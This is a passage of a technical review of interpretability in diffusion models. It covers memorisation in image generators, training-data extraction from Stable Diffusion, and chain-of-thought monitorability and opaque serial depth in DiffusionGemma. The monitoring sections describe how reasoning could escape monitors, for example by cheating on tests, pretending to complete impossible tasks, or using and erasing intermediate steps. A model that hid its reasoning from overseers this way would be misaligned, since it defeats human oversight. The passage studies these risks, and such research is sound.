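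The two accounts can be reconciled. The architecture seems to limit which patterns a network can learn, and the data determine which of those it learns. Kamb and Ganguli found that on faces, where eyes and mouths are always in similar places, patches tied to their original positions described the U-Net better, while patches that could move freely described the ResNet better. The U-Net's neighbourhood can cover the whole picture, but the ResNet's covers at most 17 by 17 pixels.

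### Networks that share no training images

A network that generalises should learn much the same thing from any large sample of similar images. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues tested this in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023). They trained pairs of U-Nets on face photographs, with no image shared between the two networks' training sets, then generated a picture from each network, starting from the same noise.

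Two networks trained on separate sets of at most 100 photographs produced near copies of their own training images, so their outputs differed. With 1,000 photographs in each set, the outputs resembled training images but were distorted. With 100,000, the two networks produced almost the same face, and it resembled no photograph in either set.

Copying can't explain this agreement, because the networks had no photograph in common. The result is also evidence that locality isn't a fixed limit of convolutional networks. The same U-Nets reproduced whole faces when they had few to learn from, which a strictly local network could not do reliably. The mosaic theory is better understood as describing how such networks behave once they have too many images to memorise.

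The agreement concerns outputs only, and the two networks may still arrange their internal coordinates differently.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues also examined how the networks remove noise. Around any given noisy image $y$, the output of a network without additive constants is

$$f(y) = \sum_k \lambda_k(y)\,\langle y, e_k(y)\rangle\, e_k(y),$$

so the network measures the image along directions $e_k$, shrinks each part by a factor $\lambda_k$, and adds the parts up. The Wiener filter does this too, but it uses the same directions for every image. The network's directions change with the image. They look like waves that run along contours and across smooth regions, a pattern the researchers call a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis.

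To find out whether the network or the data produced the waves, researchers trained the network on artificial images for which other directions are better. It mostly found the better directions but kept some wave-like ones, which made its denoising worse than it could have been. This is evidence that the architecture and training, as well as the data, help produce the waves. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) also supports the wave-like pattern in convolutional networks, but reports that diffusion transformers do not appear to favour it.

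### When memorisation sets in

A large enough network could represent the exact minimiser, so something must keep training from reaching it. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, found that limited training time is much of the reason. They trained U-Nets on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale face images of 32 by 32 pixels and checked the generated images throughout training. They counted an image as memorised if it was less than a third as far from the nearest training image as from the second nearest.

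The 4-million-parameter networks reached their best picture quality after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of how many faces they were trained on. They began to copy training images later, after roughly 300 steps for every image in the training set, or about 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and 3 million for 10,000. A developer who stops training between these two points gets good new pictures from a network that would have memorised its data if training had continued.

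Bonnaire and colleagues also trained networks on the whole data set at every step, so that after a given number of steps all the networks had seen each image equally often. Larger sets still delayed memorisation, so the delay does not arise only because a network sees each image less often when there are more of them.

They attribute the delay to the shape of the minimiser. In the two-point example with a noise variance of 0.36, the estimate rises from −0.22 to 0.22 as the noisy value goes from −0.1 to 0.1. With a noise variance of 0.04, it jumps from about −0.99 to 0.99 over the same range. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions before jagged ones, so they first learn a smooth approximation that depends little on the particular training images, and learn the sharp jumps between those images only much later.

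Wider networks reached good quality sooner and also memorised sooner. If the training set is large enough relative to the network, the network cannot represent the function that minimises the training loss, so it should never fully memorise the data. The face experiments used only networks with 1 to 16 million parameters, trained with plain gradient descent. Most developers use the Adam optimiser instead, which produced the same two stages on synthetic data in far fewer steps.

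### Modular addition in a diffusion transformer

New faces only have to look plausible, but the new images in a study of modular addition also had to show the correct answer. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) let the letters A to W stand for the numbers 0 to 22. Their diffusion transformer receives pictures of two letters and has to generate a picture of the letter for their sum, starting again from 0 after 22. For example, U (20) plus F (5) is 25, which wraps around to 2, so the model should generate a C.

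The network was trained on 90% of the possible pairs and tested on the rest. When a pair such as U and F was held out, its reverse, F and U, was also held out, so the network could not succeed by reversing a pair it had seen. The loss doesn't determine the answer for the held-out pairs, because they never occur in training.

In the simplest version, each letter had one fixed picture and the network had a single transformer layer. The network soon got the training pairs right but stayed near chance on new pairs for a long time, then improved abruptly to almost perfect accuracy. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". Bonnaire and colleagues found the reverse order, with their networks generalising first and copying after longer training. But their networks memorised pictures, while this one memorised which answer goes with which pair.

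The researchers found that the network places the letters around circles. On the basic circle, number $n$ sits at an angle of $360n/23$ degrees, so U is at 313 degrees and F is at 78. Their sum is 391 degrees, which is the same direction as 31 degrees, the position of C. A network can add angles using products of sines and cosines:

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b.$$

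Attention can supply these products because it multiplies a token's attention weights, which depend on one letter, by the vectors the token reads, which depend on the other. Kim, Park and colleagues found single sines and cosines in the attention step and mostly products at the input to the following MLP, concentrated on four circles with different spacings. When they projected that input onto directions associated with the correct answers, the products matched the addition formula with the right signs and nearly equal weights, and explained 87% to 96% of the variation. The layer therefore contains the products the algorithm uses. Removing the four frequencies and checking whether the answers fail would test more directly whether the network depends on them.

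The single-layer network failed to generalise when each letter had 256 handwritten versions, even when the researchers made the network wider. Adding an MLP before the attention step solved the problem by clustering the handwritten versions by letter, and accuracy on new pairs reached 94%.

This version generates a picture over 50 denoising steps, and it seems to do the arithmetic early. The researchers replaced the partly finished answer with a noisy picture of a wrong letter. The network could correct the letter in the early steps, but never did from step 20 onwards. The concentration on a few frequencies also broke down at about step 20. Across several number ranges and two handwriting collections, the step with the sharpest breakdown predicted when correction failed, with an $R^2$ of 0.84. The failure to correct is weaker evidence by itself, because the wrong letter may by then be clear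 enough for ordinary denoising to preserve it.

The mosaic theory could describe how such a network draws the strokes of a C, but not why it draws a C instead of a D, because that choice depends on two other complete pictures. Kim, Park and colleagues leave open how far the mechanism extends beyond modular addition, which has an unusually neat solution that researchers already knew from language-model experiments.

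### From small models to Stable Diffusion

Large models also produce mostly new images, but they sometimes copy training images. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) searched for copies in the output of Stable Diffusion, an 890-million-parameter model trained on 160 million images. They generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 training images with the most near-duplicates, 175 million pictures in total. If at least ten pictures for one caption were almost identical despite different starting noise, they compared that caption's pictures with the training data.

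They found 94 images that met a strict limit on pixel distance, and 109 when they included near copies identified by eye. That is about 0.03% of the captions they tried. A recognisable new picture of Barack Obama did not count, because it matched no particular photograph. Most of the extracted images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, though they deliberately favoured such images in their search. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey, reports that removing duplicates reduces memorisation.

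Duplicates probably matter because they gain weight in the exact minimiser's average. If +1 appeared 100 times in the two-point training set, its weight at 0.2 would rise from 0.71 to 0.996. Prompts probably matter for a similar reason. If a caption belongs to only one photograph, the minimiser averages over that photograph alone, so even a network that only approximates the minimiser will produce a copy.

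Diffusion models can also reproduce training images that appear only once. Imagen, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images and 3 of 500 unusual images that appeared only once. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000 such unusual images. Nasr and colleagues attribute the difference to Imagen's larger size, longer training and smaller data set, an explanation that fits the pattern Bonnaire and colleagues later found in small networks. But the small-network experiments show when a model as a whole starts to memorise. Stable Diffusion copied a few images while producing new ones for nearly every other prompt, so for large models researchers also need to know which images are likely to be copied.

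The argument about the exact minimiser applies to a model of any size, because it depends only on the loss and the training set. The theories of how networks deviate from that minimiser are less general. Kamb and Ganguli, and Lukoianov and colleagues, tested theirs only on images of at most 64 by 64 pixels, without text prompts. Stable Diffusion works on compressed latents, uses attention and follows a prompt. The drop to 0.77 shows that attention alone weakens the mosaic theory.

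Linear theories may also apply to large models. The Kempner Institute's *The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models* uses the Wiener filter to explain why the path from noise to picture stays close to a two-dimensional plane, even in models as large as Stable Diffusion. This explanation covers the overall course of denoising but omits most of what distinguishes one picture from another. According to *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026), finding a simple general theory in which the training data enter through only a few quantities is still an open problem.

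Researchers can use the mosaic formula to predict a small network's picture from its training images without naming any internal features. In Stable Diffusion, they can name features and steer them to change the picture, but they can't yet predict the finished picture from the training images this way.

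## DiffusionGemma and reasoning in text diffusion

Most of the strongest language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can read it, and developers often use a second model to check it for problems such as cheating on a test or obeying instructions planted in a web page. Text diffusion models could weaken this check because they revise a whole block of text over several denoising steps, much as Stable Diffusion revises a picture.

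In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) studied a text diffusion model that their own company, Google DeepMind, had just released. They compared DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary language model Google adapted it from.

### Refining 256 tokens at once

Simpler text diffusion models, such as LLaDA and Dream, use masks as their noise. During training, a program hides a random share $t$ of the tokens in a passage, and the network predicts the hidden ones from the rest, $\tilde x$:

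$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}} -\log p_\theta(x_i \mid \tilde x)\right].$$

To generate text, the network starts from a row of masks and predicts every token. A program keeps some of the predictions, masks the others again and repeats the process. Only tokens and masks pass from one step to the next.

DiffusionGemma also passes a dense vector for each position. It works on a canvas of 256 tokens for up to 48 steps:

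1. Fill the canvas with random tokens and set all the vectors to zero.
2. Run the network on the prompt, the canvas and the vectors. Each position on the canvas can take in information from every other, including later ones. The network returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position.
3. At each position, average the embeddings of all tokens, weighted by these probabilities. (An embedding is the vector that represents a token at the network's input.) The result is the position's new vector.
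4. Sample a token at each position. Keep the tokens at the positions where the network is most certain and put random tokens everywhere else.
5. Return to step 2 with the new canvas and vectors, and stop once the predictions are confident and no longer change.

For longer texts, the program adds the finished canvas to the prompt and starts a new one.

In step 4, the program ranks the positions by entropy, a measure of the network's uncertainty about a token. It keeps as many of the lowest-entropy positions as it can, provided that their entropies, excluding the largest, add up to at most 0.1. With entropies of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.4 and 0.9, it keeps the first four, because the first three add up to 0.09. It doesn't keep the fifth, because the first four add up to 0.49. The program selects again from scratch at every step, so a token kept earlier can become random again.

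The vectors can carry information that the canvas does not show. If the network gives "8" a probability of 60% and "9" a probability of 40%, the canvas shows at most one of them. The vector is $0.6\,e_8 + 0.4\,e_9$, where $e_8$ and $e_9$ are the embeddings of the two digits, so both options reach the next step.

### How much computation can go unwritten

In an ordinary language model, information flows from earlier layers to later ones. A result from the last layer can return to the first only as a token the model has written. If a problem needs more consecutive steps than the layers allow, the model has to write some of them down. DiffusionGemma can also send results back to the first layer through its vectors, up to 47 times before it finishes a canvas.

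Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this argument into a number. They describe a network as a circuit of simple operations, each with at most two inputs. The depth of a function $f$ is the length of the longest path through the shallowest circuit $C$ that computes it:

$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{\text{paths } P \text{ in } C} \text{Length}(P).$$

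The minimum is over circuits of reasonable size only, because an enormous lookup table could compute any function in a few steps. Opaque serial depth is the largest such depth between states that people can read.

The smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Adding four numbers takes two operations in sequence, because the circuit can add two pairs in parallel and then add the two sums.

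- The first hidden layer multiplies and applies a nonlinear function, for a depth of 2.
- The second multiplies, adds four numbers and applies the function again, for a depth of 4.
- The output multiplies and adds four numbers, for a depth of 3.

The total is 9. Running the network five times, each time on its previous output, would give an opaque serial depth of 45 if nobody could read those outputs and 9 if people could.

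Finding the shallowest circuit for a large model is impractical, so researchers calculate an upper bound from the way its code computes the function. Engels and colleagues obtained these bounds for a context of 256,000 tokens:

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if people cannot read the passed vectors | 608,016 | 28.6 |
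| DiffusionGemma, if they can | 23,571 | 1.1 |

The middle row assumes all 48 steps, the worst case. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16, which would make it roughly 8 to 10 times as deep as Gemma 4.

These bounds are loose because both models send each token to a few specialised subnetworks, and the program that calculates the bounds counts the sorting this involves, although the sorting only saves time. This is probably why the larger Gemma 4 31B has a bound of only 13,750. For an idealised model, the ratio between the two cases is close to the number of steps, so the true ratio at 48 steps could be higher than 28.6.

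### Whether people can read the passed vectors

DiffusionGemma therefore looks either far more opaque than Gemma 4 or about as opaque, depending on whether people can read the vectors. To test whether they can, Engels and colleagues limited the information the vectors could carry. At each position, they kept the probabilities of the most likely tokens, spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary, and calculated the vector from the result. For example, if a position had probabilities of 0.70 and 0.25 for two tokens and tiny values for the others, the new vector would identify only those two.

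Keeping either eight tokens per position or every token with a probability above 0.03 was enough to match the unmodified model on tests of coding, mathematics and science. So on average, DiffusionGemma doesn't need the finer detail in its vectors, though it may on particular problems.

A short list of tokens is readable only if the tokens mean what they appear to mean. The researchers generated answers to 800 prompts from real chats and compared the tokens above the 0.03 threshold with the finished text. Even at the first steps, more than 85% matched or resembled a final token within ten positions. Most of them therefore seem to be guesses about the answer rather than part of a separate line of reasoning. When the researchers used the eight most likely tokens instead, many more neither matched nor resembled a nearby final token, especially in late steps, when the network assigns nearly all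 the probability to one token and the other seven are mostly noise.

The criterion was generous, because a token counted as similar if it was among the 50 nearest neighbours of any of up to 21 final tokens. Commas and common words would often pass by chance. A guess about one token, such as whether it is "8" or "9", can also influence the calculation at another position. Engels and colleagues say their argument is not conclusive and that calling such vectors interpretable could lead people to overlook deceptive reasoning.

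Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count DiffusionGemma as a model of high opaque depth despite these results. For them, a state is readable only if it meets three conditions:

- Pre-training taught the model to produce human text, or similar material, at that point.
- The state can contain only tokens whose meanings come from that training.
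- No later change makes the model treat those tokens as a different kind of data.

LLaDA and Dream pass only tokens between steps and meet the conditions, but DiffusionGemma's weighted averages of embeddings do not. Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubt that reading internal vectors can fully replace written reasoning, and they expect reading vectors to work less well as models grow.

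The disagreement is partly about when a developer needs the answer. A company can apply Redwood's standard before training a model, because the standard depends only on the design and the training plan. The DeepMind test requires a finished model, but it measures what that model's vectors contain. But under Redwood's standard, a chain of thought still counts as readable even if later training has turned it into gibberish, and a positive result for DiffusionGemma on the DeepMind test may not hold for its successors.

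Engels and colleagues make that last point. Because DiffusionGemma calculates its vectors from token embeddings, the vectors stay close to directions that represent words. A model with a different design, or one given much more training that rewards only correct final answers, might not have this property. Future models may also use much larger canvases, which would leave more room for reasoning before any text is final.

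### Readable states and a readable process

Engels and colleagues distinguish two kinds of transparency. Variable transparency means people understand snapshots of the model's state, such as the canvas after step 5. Algorithmic transparency means they can use the snapshots to work out how the model reached its answer. An ordinary chain of thought often provides both, because it tends to set out the reasoning in order. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had warned that text diffusion might lose algorithmic transparency even if its opaque serial depth stayed low.

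One of their prompts asks how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and tells the model to state the answer before the reasoning. An ordinary model that obeyed would have to settle on a number before writing any of the calculation. DiffusionGemma proceeded differently:

1. At step 3, it was split between a one-digit and a two-digit answer, with 12 as the likeliest two-digit number. The rest of the sentence appeared in two overlapping versions, one shifted by a position to make room for the extra digit.
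2. At step 4, it settled on one digit and preferred 9.
3. Over the next three steps, it filled in the reasoning, including the square roots of 400 and 800, and changed the answer to 8 with much more confidence.

The correct answer is 8, for the squares of 21 to 28 (or 9 if 400 itself is counted). The steps suggest that the reasoning came first and led the model to correct its answer, though someone who saw only the finished text might take the reasoning for a justification added afterward. In other runs, the model settled on a wrong answer early and kept it, especially when a correction would have shifted the words that followed.

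The finished text can also leave out something the model used. In another test, DiffusionGemma had to continue a Fibonacci-like sequence, in which each term depends on earlier ones, and replace any 3 in the units place with "Gold". For example, the sequence 5, 8, 13, 21, 34 would become 5, 8, 1Gold, 21, 34. The model needs the 13 to calculate 21, but 13 must not appear in the answer. In some runs, DiffusionGemma first wrote the 3, filled in the later terms, and replaced the 3 with "Gold" once those terms stopped changing. In others, "Gold" remained its second or third choice and never replaced the digit.

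Engels and colleagues conclude that the 3 was causally necessary for the later terms. The order of events suggests this, but researchers could test it more directly by replacing the 3 with a 4 during an early step. If the later terms changed to match, the model must have been using the digit on the canvas. Nothing was really hidden in this example, because a reader who knows the rule can recover the 3. The concern is that a future model could use and erase intermediate steps that nobody can recover from the final text.

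The researchers also found more ordinary patterns. DiffusionGemma estimates the length of its answer almost at once. When asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, it predicted after one step that everything beyond position 55 would be empty, and the answer came to 50 tokens. In code, it often writes the main loop before the variables the loop needs. It may also predict a word such as "bracket" before settling on its position, and it then gives the word some probability at several neighbouring positions. The researchers looked for cases in which the model similarly gave some probability to two answers with quite different meanings, but found no convincing example.

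A saved record of every step would help people reconstruct the process, but only roughly. In *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) recorded when DiffusionGemma first fixed each token in 600 answers. They measured the order with a rank correlation that is 1 for strict left-to-right writing and 0 for no preferred direction. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.60 for mathematics, code, facts and open-ended questions, and about −0.04 for structured data (JSON). On mathematics, the model fixed about 25 tokens at a time, and people cannot tell from the record which of those depended on which. In 380 of the 600 answers, the model also released at least one token it had already fixed.

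### Monitoring the finished text

Monitorability is how well an observer can infer properties of a model's behaviour from its written reasoning and output. Engels and colleagues measured it with a public set of tests that Guan and colleagues developed in 2025. In one kind of test, the researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question and check whether a monitor can tell from the model's text that the hint influenced the model. In another, the problem can only be solved with certain known theorems, and the monitor looks for evidence that the model used one. In a third, the task is impossible, for instance because the chart needed to answer the question is missing, and the monitor looks for signs that the model pretended to do it.

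DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 scored about the same, but several things limit the comparison:

- **Length.** DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought on every test, and the researchers had no setting to equalise them. Guan and colleagues had found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, so this difference probably worked against DiffusionGemma.
- **Several canvases.** The answers ran over many canvases, and DiffusionGemma writes one canvas after another, as an ordinary model writes tokens. Reasoning that fits within one canvas might be harder to monitor, and the tests did not measure this separately.
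- **Missing tests.** Only six of the 12 data sets allowed a comparison. In five, at least one model hardly reacted to the change in the prompt. In the sixth, the only one with impossible tasks, DiffusionGemma never misbehaved, so there was nothing for a monitor to catch.

The result is therefore good evidence that moving to text diffusion did not badly damage this model's monitorability on long answers to these kinds of questions. Monitoring the intermediate steps as well might catch more, but it would be slower and more expensive because the monitor would have to read many versions of every canvas.

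### Features and circuits in other text diffusion models

The tokens on a canvas don't explain what happens inside the network during a step, so researchers have begun to study this with tools they developed for language models and image generators. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on six layers each of Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. Because the text is always partly masked, they trained separate autoencoders on masked and visible positions.

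Replacing a language model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions usually makes the model's predictions worse. In the early layers of the diffusion models Dream and LLaDA, it sometimes made them better, an effect that was weak or absent in comparable ordinary models. The autoencoder may be removing noise that the masks introduce. If so, it is changing the model's computation, and lower prediction error doesn't show that the autoencoder is more faithful to the model.

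Wang and colleagues tested whether the features were understandable by having language models write descriptions of them and score those descriptions, much as Bills and colleagues had done for GPT-2's neurons. A study with human readers, like Colin and colleagues' tests of vision models, would be useful.

Wang and colleagues also steered the models by adding a feature's direction at each of 30 denoising steps. They report that this often works better than steering an ordinary language model, with overall scores typically two to ten times as high in deep layers. The size of the advantage depends heavily on the layer. They compared Dream with Qwen2.5-7B, the ordinary model from which other researchers had made it. In the middle layers, the intended concept became about as prominent in Dream's text as in Qwen's. At layer 23, the best increases in prominence were 0.35 for Dream and 0.28 for Qwen.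 At the last layer tested, they were 0.33 and 0.03, so the largest ratio arises mainly because steering Qwen hardly worked there.

Because Dream was converted from Qwen2.5-7B, researchers can also compare the network's circuits before and after its conversion to diffusion. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, did this for Qwen2.5-7B and Dream, and for LLaMA-2-7B and DiffuLLaMA. For each model and task, they estimated how much every connection between components contributed to the right answer and kept the top 1,000. They then measured the Jaccard overlap between the original and converted models' sets, and the average layer at which the important computation took place.

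Two of the four tasks depend mainly on earlier text: working out which person in a story receives something, and naming a year later than a given one. The other two depend on the whole sequence: combining numbers to reach a target, and filling a gap in a passage. The table gives the results for Qwen and Dream:

| Task | Overlap of connections | Average layer, Qwen | Average layer, Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
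| Who receives it | 0.193 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Later year | 0.290 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Reach a target number | 0.008 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Fill a gap | 0.225 | 13.7 | 3.8 |

An overlap of 0.193 means that the two sets share about 324 of each set's 1,000 connections, and an overlap of 0.008 means about 16. The shared connections mattered in the first task, since removing them reduced accuracy to 28.1%, while removing the same number of unshared ones left it at 92.4%.

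Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion preserves the old circuits where they still suit the task and reorganises them where the model has to consider the whole sequence. The shift to earlier layers supports this in both pairs of models. The overlap supports it less well, since Qwen kept more of its connections when filling a gap than in the first task. Conversion changed both the training data and the objective, so we can't tell from this study which of them caused the shift.

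Conversion also made individual components less specialised. In the year task, one measure of how strongly the influential components favour particular tokens fell from 3.1 in Qwen to 0.09 in Dream. The change was smaller in the other pair because LLaMA's components were already less specialised. Dream solved 47.7% of the target-number problems and Qwen solved 23.6%, so on this task the more capable model had components that are harder to label individually. But a single component can mix several features, and a dictionary might still separate those features.

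Diffusion may also make some kinds of interpretation easier. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which presents a text diffusion model trained to be interpretable, argues that a mask is a natural baseline for measuring how much a word mattered, and that generation in any order allows cleaner interventions.

### Unwritten reasoning in larger language models

A model does not need a new design to do more of its reasoning unwritten. Engels and colleagues cite several studies of recent ordinary language models as evidence that unwritten reasoning increases as models get larger:

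- The models can increasingly combine several facts in a single pass through the network, as in finding the capital of the state that contains Dallas.
- Without a chain of thought, they can complete tasks that would take a person longer than the tasks earlier models managed.
- Some do better at mathematics when they receive meaningless filler tokens before answering, which give them more room to compute but carry no readable reasoning.

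Recent models differ from older ones in their data and training as well as their size, so these studies don't isolate the effect of size. But all three trends suggest that stronger models need to write down less.

Greater depth may not be the main reason. Under Redwood's definition, the opaque serial depth of a standard transformer is roughly

$$L\,(4\log_2 d + \log_2 S + 17),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ the length of its vectors and $S$ the number of tokens in the context. A model with 48 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a context of 262,144 tokens has a depth of $48 \times (48 + 18 + 17) = 3{,}984$. Doubling the length of the vectors raises this by only about 5%, while doubling the number of layers doubles it. (Redwood counts operations differently from DeepMind, so its figures aren't comparable with those for DiffusionGemma.) Sheffield and colleagues found that the depth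 of models with public weights has grown slowly in recent years.

If depth has changed little while unwritten reasoning has increased, newer models are probably making better use of the depth they have. Opaque serial depth limits how long a chain of unwritten reasoning can be, but it doesn't measure how much reasoning a model does within that limit. Developers therefore also have to test monitorability directly. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability was substantially lower in GPT-6 Astra than in earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

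## Steerling-8B and models trained to be readable

Probes, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs interpret a model after it has been trained. Developers can also train a model to be readable. If stronger models have to be more opaque, this training should reduce capability more as models grow. Guide Labs, which developed the text diffusion model Steerling-8B, claims in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that the reduction stays small and that readability improves with scale.

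### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck is a layer whose entries stand for concepts that people chose in advance. The output depends on the input only through those entries. Koh and colleagues introduced the idea for classifiers in 2020. One function maps the input to concept strengths, $c = \phi(x)$, and another computes the answer from them, $y = \psi(c)$. A bird classifier might first estimate "red wings" and "hooked beak", then add up the evidence for each species. Training needs labels for both the concepts and the answers, and penalises errors in both.

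No list of concepts covers everything in a picture or a text, so in 2024 Ismail and colleagues gave generative models some unnamed variables $u$ alongside the named concepts $c$. Both determine the output, and an extra loss discourages $u$ from duplicating $c$. The unnamed variables protect capability, but people can't read the information they carry.

A named variable can also encode information that its name doesn't indicate, a problem called concept leakage. For example, a variable labelled "sports" might also encode gender. Someone could then calculate the variable's effect on the output correctly and still wrongly attribute that effect to sports alone.

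### Where the 33,000 concepts come from

Guide Labs found no list of concepts broad enough for training a language model, so it built one by machine:

1. A language model, Mistral-Small, wrote short tags for 44 million passages, which gave about 14 million different tags.
2. A program grouped similar tags. Mistral-Small named each coherent group, and the team merged near-duplicates. This left over 33,000 concepts, such as "academic and commercial publishing".
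3. A smaller model learned to assign the concepts to text and labelled about 11 billion passages.

To check the names, nine people looked at lists of words unusually common in passages with a given concept. They said the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses and did not in 17%. Eight people then rated names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who had written them. Machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people averaged 3.50, while names of related but different concepts averaged 2.72 or less.

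The names suit the word lists well, but the study didn't test whether the labels were attached to the right passages. In a separate test, Mistral-Small rated how strongly the assigned concepts were present in the passages, and they averaged 2.94 on a scale where 3 means "moderately present". Neither test measured what Steerling's own variables respond to after training.

The labels indicate only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage. Steerling estimates a strength $k_t$ for the concept at each token $t$ and combines these strengths into a probability for the whole passage, $1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$. For example, strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three tokens give $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.64$. Training compares this probability with the label.

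### An exact sum with a remainder

After its last transformer layer, Steerling has a vector $h$ for each position in the text. The concept layer splits this vector into three parts:

$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon.$$

Here $k_i$ is the strength of named concept $i$ and $K_i$ is its learned direction. Similarly, $u_j$ and $U_j$ are the strength and direction of unnamed concept $j$, one of about 101,000, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at each position. The score for an output token $y$ is $h \cdot W_y$, where $W_y$ is that token's direction, so the score is also a sum of contributions from the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the remainder.

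Suppose $h = (3, 2)$ and the direction for the token "goal" is $(1, 0.5)$, which gives "goal" a score of 4:

| Part | Vector | Contribution to "goal" |
|---|---|---|
| "Football", strength 0.8, direction (2, 1) | (1.6, 0.8) | 2.00 |
| "Contract law", strength 0.1, direction (−2, 1) | (−0.2, 0.1) | −0.15 |
| An unnamed concept, strength 0.5, direction (2, 0.8) | (1.0, 0.4) | 1.20 |
| Remainder | (0.6, 0.7) | 0.95 |
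| Total | (3, 2) | 4.00 |

The sum is exact because the remainder is, by definition, whatever the concepts leave over. It would be just as exact with random directions in place of the learned ones. The training is what makes the decomposition informative, and Guide Labs used several methods to push $h$ into the concepts:

- The program sometimes deletes the remainder during training, so the model can't depend on it.
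- A loss trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce whatever the named ones miss.
- The program replaces the model's estimates of the named concepts with the true labels, always at first and about half the time for most of the main training run. This limits leakage, because the labels contain nothing beyond the concepts themselves. A shorter second stage, called mid-training, phases the replacement out.

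Guide Labs also tried a version without the remainder, but it was so much less capable that the team kept the remainder. This result shows a direct trade-off between readability and capability, although the paper argues that the trade-off is small.

The sum describes only the last step of the computation. It can show that "football" raised the score of "goal", but not how the earlier layers identified football as the topic. Guide Labs acknowledges this and doesn't claim that people can understand the whole model. A contribution to a token's score also doesn't necessarily change the output. If "football" raised every token's score by 2, the probabilities would stay the same, because softmax depends only on differences between scores.

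Because the list of concepts is fixed before training, each named concept keeps its name and labels in every training run. This is an advantage over sparse autoencoders, whose entries often change when researchers retrain them. The unnamed concepts have no fixed labels, so they can still change between runs.

### What the concept layer costs

To measure the cost, Guide Labs trained ordinary next-token models and text diffusion models, each with and without the concept layer. For each compute budget $C$, the team estimated the lowest loss that any model size could reach, then fitted a power law, $L^*(C) = a\,C^{\alpha}$:

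| Type of model | $\alpha$ without the layer | $\alpha$ with the layer | Fall in loss from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | −0.070 | 13% without, 15% with |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 | 11% without, 15% with |

Guide Labs describes the performance penalty from the concept layer as a small, fixed offset, but the offset is in the exponent, not the loss. Taken literally, the fits imply that models with the concept layer improve faster. This is probably because the layer held back the smallest models, as the team also says. It has the same number of concepts at every size, so it makes up about 89% of the smallest model's parameters but only 4% of Steerling's. The fits are therefore evidence that the penalty doesn't grow over the range tested, but they don't show a fixed increase in loss.

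The tests also cover a narrower range of compute than the three orders of magnitude the paper describes. The listed budgets run from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations for models without the layer, a factor of about 17, and from $10^{19}$ to $3.1 \times 10^{20}$ for models with it, a factor of about 31. The data can't support a comparison of diffusion models at unlimited compute. The fits give a lower loss there with the layer (1.94) than without it (2.66), but the 90% interval around 1.94 runs from about 0.14 to 2.47.

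Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest budget in these tests. A curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72, so Steerling gives the right token roughly 10% less probability than predicted. The forecast was fairly good for such a large extrapolation, but it can't show how much the layer hurts performance at this size, because Guide Labs didn't compare Steerling with an otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without the layer.

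Benchmarks give a rougher estimate of how much capability Steerling loses by being readable. It averaged 51.6% on seven tests, 6.2 points (about 11%) below the 57.8% average of six open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Steerling did better than LLaMA2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%), but much worse than OLMo 2 7B (67.3%) and the diffusion model LLaDA 8B (61.8%). After training to follow instructions, Steerling averaged 33.6% on six tests, compared with 45.4% for five similar models.

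The other models were trained on different text and with more compute, so the gap could be larger or smaller than the drop in performance the layer itself causes. Guide Labs attributes some of the weaknesses to other choices, such as including little mathematics and code in the main training run and hiding too many tokens late in that run.

### Whether readability grows with scale

Guide Labs measured readability in four ways, and all four improved with compute in both kinds of model. The company also used the small models to predict Steerling's values:

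| Measure | What it measures | Better if | Predicted | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
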